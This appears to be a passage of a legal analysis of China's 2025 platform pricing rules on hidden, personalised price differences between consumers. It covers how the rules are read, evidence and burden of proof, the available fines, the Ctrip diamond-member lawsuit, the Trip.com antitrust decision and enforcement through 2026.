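### What the price is based on

The list of prohibited grounds is open-ended, since Article 15 refers to information "such as" willingness to pay and habits. A phone model would be covered if the platform used it as a sign of income. The new-customer coupon is less clear, because the platform may just want more customers and have no view on what a newcomer will pay. But the test in Article 15 is what information the price is based on, whatever the seller's motive, and a record of past bookings is information about consumption habits.

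Some hidden price differences don't depend on the buyer. ZipRecruiter, for example, quoted its prices at random. If a Chinese hotel app secretly did this to consumers, Article 15 would probably not apply, because a random price isn't based on anyone's habits or means. Article 9 of the 2024 regulations probably would apply, because it prohibits sellers from setting different prices for the same good or service under equal trading conditions without the consumer's knowledge, whatever the prices are based on. The 2021 guidelines accept random treatment under fair platform rules as a justification, but Article 9 doesn't.

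Sellers also test random prices to work out personalized ones, as ZipRecruiter did. Strict enforcement of Article 9 would therefore make secret personalized prices harder to develop, as well as illegal to charge.

Suppose two passengers in the rain example request the same trip from the same corner at the same moment, and the app charges one 45 yuan and the other 52. Rain explains why both pay more than 30 yuan, but not the 7 yuan difference. If the difference comes from an estimate of how badly the second passenger wants to get home, it meets the test in Article 15, and a notice about bad-weather surcharges does not disclose it.

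### Whether consumers know

The legislator in the flight case discovered the price gap by comparing phones. If he had done so before paying and still bought the more expensive ticket, the platform could argue that the ban did not apply because he knew about the gap. That would be strange, because the ban would protect only people who failed to notice. But Article 15 prohibits *setting* different prices without consumers' knowledge, so the natural test is what the platform had told its customers by the time it set the price. Allen & Gledhill's paraphrase, "without adequate transparency to the consumer", also focuses on the platform's conduct rather than the buyer's knowledge.

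For the same reason, users' general suspicion of platforms should not count as knowledge.

### From "unfair" to "unknown"

Under earlier provisions against big-data price discrimination, the test was whether the price difference was fair. Jiao quotes Article 15 of the Ministry of Culture and Tourism's rules on online travel, in force since October 2020. It bars travel companies from abusing big-data analysis to set unfair trading conditions based on travellers' past purchases and preferences. The article covers only one industry and does not define "unfair".

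The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, extended the idea to every business that uses personal data in automated decisions. Article 24 requires these decisions to be transparent and their results to be fair, and prohibits unreasonable differences in price and other trading conditions. Article 21 of the provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, applies nearly the same test to companies that use algorithms to sell to consumers. These companies must not exploit characteristics such as consumers' preferences and trading habits.

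The 2024 consumer regulations replaced the test of whether a price difference was reasonable with a test of whether the consumer knew about it. Article 15 of the 2025 Rules uses this knowledge test and adds a list of personal characteristics like the one in the algorithm provisions.

The platform-rule measures that SAMR and the CAC issued on 18 December 2025 came into force on 1 February 2026, about ten weeks before the 2025 Rules. As Xin reports in *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination*, the measures bar platforms from using data, algorithms or platform rules to charge different prices for the same thing under similar conditions. They apply to platform operators, including social and livestreaming services that provide a marketplace, but not to the merchants on them. They focus on standing terms that a platform writes in advance for everybody, such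 as service agreements and trading rules, so they clearly cover a membership discount written into those terms.

The two tests can produce opposite results. Suppose a hotel app quietly gives a guest 100 yuan off her next stay because her last room was noisy. Most people would call this reasonable, but it is a hidden difference, and Article 9 has no exception for well-meant discounts. The app's operator could argue that compensation for a bad stay makes the trading conditions different. If the app instead announced on every page that customers with more than ten bookings pay 20% extra, the surcharge would pass the knowledge test but would be hard to call reasonable.

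It is easier for a regulator to judge whether consumers know about a price difference than whether the difference is reasonable. The regulator can check a page for a notice, but deciding what is reasonable means taking a side in the dispute between economists and lawyers over who deserves the surplus. A test based on consumers' knowledge is also easier for a platform to meet without changing its prices.

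### Whether disclosure makes a personal price lawful

On the permissive reading, Article 15 does not prohibit differential pricing when there is an effective notice, because the article requires every element and the notice removes one. Article 8 supports this reading. It requires sellers to publish the rules for their differential pricing, which would be odd if the agencies considered all such pricing illegal. The permissive reading also fits Wang's proposals, which centre on transparency.

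The strict reading relies on the wording of Article 8, which concerns consumers with *different* trading conditions. On this reading, the article does not permit different prices under equal conditions, and a platform cannot make them permissible by publishing its estimate of each buyer's willingness to pay. Disclosure would legitimise coupons, memberships and student discounts, but not a price fitted to one person.

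The strict reading is a weak interpretation of Article 15. If the agencies had wanted to prohibit every personalised price under equal conditions, they would not have needed to mention consumers' knowledge. Even if Article 8 doesn't authorise such prices, sellers can charge them as long as no rule forbids them.

The strict reading has a better basis outside the 2025 Rules. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law still prohibits unreasonable price differences, whether or not the buyer knows about them. The agencies could not have relaxed this national law through the 2025 Rules, and the Rules also require platforms to handle personal information lawfully when they set prices. A disclosed personalized price therefore falls outside Article 15 but must still be reasonable under Article 24.

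An announced offer of 750 yuan for first bookings and 900 yuan for everyone else should pass both tests, at least if it is temporary, because even the competition guidelines accept such offers from dominant companies. An app that announced it would estimate the most each buyer would pay and charge that amount would satisfy Article 15 but could still violate Article 24. Its best defence would be that some buyers pay less as a result. The best reply to that defence is Wang's point that the Price Law does not list a buyer's capacity to pay among the grounds for a price.

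Article 24 contains another protection that the 2025 Rules lack. A company that uses automated decisions for marketing must offer an option that isn't based on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. This plainly covers a personalised coupon that an app sends to a user's phone, but it less clearly covers the price on a listing page, where Jiao's proposed opt-out would matter most.

### What platforms have to publish

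Article 8 requires sellers to display their rules for differential prices prominently on the service page and keep them up to date. For dynamic prices, sellers must also explain which factors affect the price. If a fixed price carries a variable surcharge, the page must show the two separately. For example, a ride app that adds a 15 yuan surcharge to a 30 yuan fare must show both amounts, not just the 45 yuan total.

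How much the notice must explain depends on its purpose. A ride app can simply list weather, traffic and demand if the notice only has to warn people, but it must also state the rates if people should be able to check the price, for example that the surcharge is 50% when fewer than a certain number of drivers are free. The phrase "factors affecting the price" supports requiring only a warning, which is also more practical when a statistical model sets the price.

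For hidden differences, though, a bare list of factors seems too little, because Article 15 requires consumers to know about the difference in price. If a platform says only that "prices may vary with your booking history," the loyal guest still doesn't know whether her history raises or lowers the price, or that somebody else pays 750 yuan for the same room. To meet this standard, the platform would at least have to tell her that her price is personal and that regular customers tend to pay more. Few platforms would want to disclose this, and many might prefer to charge everyone the same.

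## Proof, penalties and enforcement

Most Chinese evidence on the prevalence of big-data price discrimination comes from surveys, which measure how many people suspect it. According to 听风译码, a Fudan University team reported in March 2025 that more than 60% of online travel users suspected a platform of doing it to them. In *从消费者权到个人信息保护*, the legal scholars Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2024) cite a Beijing Consumers Association survey in which more than 80% of respondents believed it had happened to them.

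Individual complaints are more concrete, but they often compare the wrong prices. 听风译码 describes a traveller to Japan who saw a room on Ctrip for about 7,000 yuan a night and paid 4,000 at the hotel desk. This compares the platform's price with the hotel's, so it doesn't show that Ctrip offered the room to another user for less.

Britain's competition regulator checked actual prices and told a 2018 OECD meeting that only 6% of them differed, by less than 1.6% on average. On a 900-yuan hotel room, 1.6% is about 14 yuan. Wang notes that the regulator looked at few markets and considered only one customer characteristic, although characteristics can interact. For example, if a model raises prices only for regular customers who book late at night, a tester who varies the booking history at noon will find no difference. The British result is a good reason not to treat the survey figures as measurements,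 but it is weak evidence about Chinese travel apps in 2026.

### Why two phones prove little

Consumers usually test for price discrimination at home by searching for the same flight on two phones. If one phone shows 1,000 yuan and the other 1,120, an 80-yuan coupon on the first phone and a 40-yuan fare rise between the searches would explain the 120-yuan gap.

Wen and Zhu describe a 2019 food-delivery case in Changsha that the platform won by showing only that its delivery fees changed over time. The court concluded that orders placed at different times were not comparable and that the customer had not proved the use of big data. Wen and Zhu find this unconvincing and would have required the platform to explain why the fee changed and by what standard.

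Even if a coupon explains a price difference, the platform may still have discriminated by sending the coupon only to people it expected to shop elsewhere. Investigators could check this in the platform's own logs, but not from screenshots.

| Possible cause of the gap | What the logs would have to contain |
|---|---|
| Timing | The exact time of each search and each price change |
| Stock | The fare class and number of seats left at each search |
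| Coupons | Every discount applied, and the rule that decided who got it |
| Personalised pricing | The data on each user that went into the price, and the version of the model |

With these records, an investigator could rerun the search and change only the buyer's history. If the price rises from 1,000 to 1,120 yuan when the investigator adds ten past bookings, the history caused the increase.

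Two customers may see different prices because of a random test. 听风译码 recounts that in 2000 Amazon offered the same DVD to a new customer for $22.74 and to an existing one for $26.24, then said it had been testing prices at random. To rule out a random test, an investigator would compare thousands of new and regular customers who searched for the same thing within the same few minutes.

SAMR can investigate a platform's algorithms. When it investigated Trip.com, which runs Ctrip, it examined algorithmic code, analysed more than 10,000 gigabytes of data and consulted technical experts, according to Slaughter and May's *A Costly Trip* (2026). The investigation took about six months and concerned hotels, but the same methods would work on the prices shown to guests.

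### What platforms must keep and hand over

Article 24 of the 2025 Rules is meant to make such evidence available. According to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation rules on internet platform pricing behaviour*, platforms must set up a compliance system for pricing, appoint internal price supervisors and open public channels for complaints. They must also keep price and transaction data properly, help regulators investigate violations, register pricing algorithms where the law requires it, and cooperate with the CAC's security assessments.

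Price and transaction data should cover the first three rows of the table, at least in part. It is less clear whether platforms must keep old versions of their models or the personal data that went into each price. Without these, nobody can rerun a search from six months ago. SAMR's non-binding competition guidance for platforms, *互联网平台反垄断合规指引*, encourages companies to keep complete audit records when they correct an algorithm. The binding platform-rule measures of December 2025 require platforms to give regulators necessary data and technical support and to guarantee that the data are true, but this helps only if the data still exist.

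BCCCI's *China unveils pricing rules to promote fair competition, transparency in platform economy* says regulators were to organise self-inspections before 10 April 2026, so these could also have produced evidence. That month SAMR and two other agencies held a compliance meeting and ordered some platforms to correct problems immediately. Three companies then described their plans to a newspaper, in a report that 环球网 carries. Taobao was removing contract terms that forced merchants to cut prices, Meituan was reviewing its fees, and JD.com promised clearer price labels and promotion terms. None mentioned looking for hidden price differences between users. A self-inspection is weak evidence of whether such differences exist, since a company that found them would have to report its own violation.

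According to the same 环球网 report, once a consumer shows that prices differed on the same platform for the same product under the same conditions, the Rules shift the burden of proof to the platform, which must prove a legitimate reason. This is doubtful because the agencies removed "legitimate reason" from the final Article 15, so it would be odd if a platform could still escape liability by proving one.

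Wen and Zhu propose a similar presumption for lawsuits under the Personal Information Protection Law. The buyer would have to prove the price gap and that the platform collected personal data, and the court would then presume that the gap was unreasonable unless the platform showed otherwise. The law already presumes fault once a company has harmed somebody by violating their rights over personal data, but the buyer still has to prove the violation, which is the difficult part.

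### The rank of the 2025 Rules and the source of the fines

The legal rank of the 2025 Rules affects how regulators can enforce them. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, departmental rules can establish warnings and limited fines as penalties, but normative documents can't establish any penalties.

The 2025 Rules are best treated as a normative document because they last five years and were not issued as a numbered ministerial order, while the platform-rule measures are Order No. 116 and set their own fines (10,000 to 100,000 yuan) for some violations. The 2025 Rules also rely on higher law. BCCCI describes them as clarifying what regulators expect under existing laws. In the text that Webull reposted, the Rules' article on price fraud prohibits acts that violate Article 14(4) of the Price Law.

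A fine for a hidden price difference therefore has to come from another law. The clearest indication of which one is in the platform-rule measures, which take the penalty for their own ban on hidden price differences from Article 56(1) of the Consumer Protection Law. That article allows a fine of one to ten times the illegal gains, or up to 500,000 yuan if there are none.

Other violations of the 2025 Rules fall under other statutes. The Price Law and its penalty rules cover price fraud. For serious restrictions on merchants, Slaughter and May point to the E-Commerce Law, which allows fines of up to 2 million yuan. If a platform uses personal data to set different prices, the authorities could also apply the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. This is the fine most likely to worry a very large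 platform without a dominant position.

### A penalty under Guangdong's regulation

In the summer of 2026 Guangdong's legislature put the ban into a provincial consumer protection regulation. Wu Xuan (2026) reports in *广东出台新规，向“大数据杀熟”与“霸王条款”说“不”* that Article 12, worded almost identically to the 2025 Rules, prohibits online sellers from setting hidden price differences. If no other law or regulation sets the penalty, regulators can issue a warning, confiscate illegal gains and impose a fine on the same scale as those under Article 56(1). In serious cases they can suspend the business or revoke its licence.

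Suppose a hotel app secretly charges 2,000 regular guests 900 yuan each for a room that new guests get for 750. If the illegal gain is the 150-yuan difference per guest, it totals 300,000 yuan. The regulator can confiscate that sum and add a fine of 300,000 to 3 million yuan, so the app would lose 600,000 to 3.3 million yuan.

The app's operator could argue that its gain was smaller. If it would otherwise have charged everyone 850 yuan, each regular guest overpaid by only 50 yuan. The gain would then fall to 100,000 yuan and the maximum fine to 1 million yuan.

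SAMR faced the same problem with Trip.com. It confiscated all the commission on bookings for which the company had pushed down hotels' prices, although some guests might have booked anyway, as Slaughter and May point out. It confiscated nothing for the company's exclusive deals with hotels, because it could not identify the extra bookings they had produced.

A regulator that can't calculate the gain may have to treat the case as one without gains, where the maximum fine is 500,000 yuan. Oddly, this is higher than the maximum for a small proven gain, which is 100,000 yuan for a gain of 10,000 yuan.

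The Price Law revision, still a draft in mid-November 2026, could provide a firmer national legal basis by extending the ban on price discrimination to cover consumers. Ma (2026), in *7家平台被罚超35亿，市场监管总局上半年重拳整治“内卷式”竞争*, quotes a SAMR official saying on 7 July that the agency was advancing the revision. The official mentioned better rules for identifying below-cost selling but did not mention overcharging.

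### The Ctrip diamond member

The best-known consumer victory came in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province. The customer, Hu, was a "diamond" member of Ctrip, which promised such members 15% off. In July 2020 she paid 2,889 yuan through the app for a hotel room in Zhoushan, and learned at checkout from the hotel that its own price was 1,377.63 yuan.

In July 2021 the Keqiao District Court found that Ctrip had committed false advertising and price fraud by breaking its promise and charging the plaintiff far more than the real price. It awarded her three times the 1,511.37 yuan difference, plus 243.37 yuan that Ctrip had not yet refunded, for a total of 4,777.48 yuan.

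Hu could win without proving that an algorithm had raised her price because she was a regular customer, although the Chinese press treated this as a big-data price discrimination case. The comparison was with the hotel's own price, not with what another Ctrip user paid. Wen and Zhu cite the appeal judgment as an example of how courts handle these claims by asking whether the price was reasonable and treating one far above the market price as fraud. This approach helps somebody who paid double but does little for a guest who pays 900 yuan when others pay 750, because a court could find both prices reasonable.

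Wen and Zhu describe consumer wins in court as extremely rare. Most price gaps are only a few yuan, so a lawsuit costs far more than the consumer could recover. The loss is also hard to measure, because another customer who paid less may also have paid a personalised price, which is not necessarily the fair one.

### Competition law and the Trip.com decision

Competition law allows much larger fines, of up to 10% of annual turnover, but only against companies with a dominant position. SAMR's competition guidance warns dominant platforms not to charge similar consumers different prices based on their purchase history, devices or habits. The regulator must also show that the conduct excluded or restricted competition, and that the platform had no legitimate reason for it. Charging loyal guests more does not obviously keep rivals out of the market, so a case would be difficult to prove even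 against a dominant company.

The July 2026 decision against Trip.com concerns its treatment of hotels, not price discrimination against consumers. Slaughter and May describe two abuses. Trip.com made its top tier of hotels work with it exclusively, and it stopped others from offering lower prices on competing platforms. It enforced the price demands with automated tools that detected lower prices elsewhere, and it sometimes cut a hotel's price without the hotel's consent. The company's stock exchange filing, reposted by Webull, gives the legal basis as Article 22(4) and (5) of the Anti-Monopoly Law, which cover exclusive dealing and unreasonable conditions. The ban on treating similar customers differently is in Article 22(6).

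Trip.com's penalty of 5.179 billion yuan consists of 1.658 billion in confiscated gains and a fine of 3.521 billion, according to RTHK's *Trip.com fined 5.1b yuan for anti-monopoly violations* (2026). None of it was for overcharging regular customers. Wang writes that the investigation also touched on big-data price discrimination, but if it did, SAMR made no finding on it.

Three days after the decision, 听风译码 reports, the Shanghai consumer council described the penalty as groundwork and said the core task was ending big-data price discrimination. It wanted Ctrip to rebuild its pricing algorithm, make prices transparent, pay triple compensation up front and check prices across borders. Trip.com had announced 19 corrective measures on the day of the decision. By 听风译码's account, the only one that relates to the practice is a promise of "algorithms for good", with no audit or outside supervision.

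The decision could still make a later case easier. SAMR found that Trip.com had more than half of the online hotel-booking market every year from 2020 to 2025, so investigators looking into what its hotel guests pay would already have strong evidence of dominance.

### Enforcement since April 2026

There is no known published penalty for violating Article 15 of the 2025 Rules in the eight months since they took effect. A small local fine could have gone unnoticed, and an investigation like the one into Trip.com would barely have had time to finish. But the cases regulators did bring suggest that they have other priorities.

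The largest platform case of the spring concerned unverified takeaway sellers and brought penalties of 3.597 billion yuan against seven companies. CMS's *China regulatory update*, which covers January to April, lists no case about hidden price differences, and neither does Ma's account of SAMR's record for the first half of the year.

Ma reports that in September SAMR told hotel-booking platforms to check their own conduct against the Trip.com decision. Four days later Beijing's market regulator opened investigations into Meituan, Fliggy, Tongcheng and Tujia under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and the E-Commerce Law, which require no proof of dominance. The commentator 听风译码 (2026) explains in *四家酒旅平台被立案* that the investigations concern paid rankings, "lowest price on the web" demands and hotels' freedom to set prices. Regulators were therefore willing to act against smaller platforms, but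 they were again acting on behalf of hotels.

SAMR's notices before the two big online sales, 618 and Double 11, deal more directly with consumer prices. IT之家's *市场监管总局发布“618”合规提示* (2026) reports that in June SAMR told platforms to publish their dynamic pricing rules and check for false price cuts. In November it told them to look for price fraud and for sellers who raise prices just to discount them. Kong Dechen's *不凑单、不蹲点、不用复杂计算* (2026) describes the November notice in detail but doesn't mention hidden price differences between users.

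Kong also reports that platforms simplified their promotions for the November sale. Tmall, for example, replaced discounts for combined purchases with direct price cuts on single items. This may unintentionally help enforcement, because a platform that offers fewer coupons has fewer innocent explanations for showing different prices on two phones.

SAMR's competition plans for the next five years don't single out big-data price discrimination either. Zuo Yuqing (2026) reports in *市场监管总局：依法规制平台企业新型垄断行为* that on 2 December the agency promised more research on "lowest price on the web" demands and acquisitions that eliminate young competitors. It also promised to act against unfairly high prices and against platforms that use data and algorithms to commit monopoly violations, which could allow a case about consumer prices if the platform is dominant.
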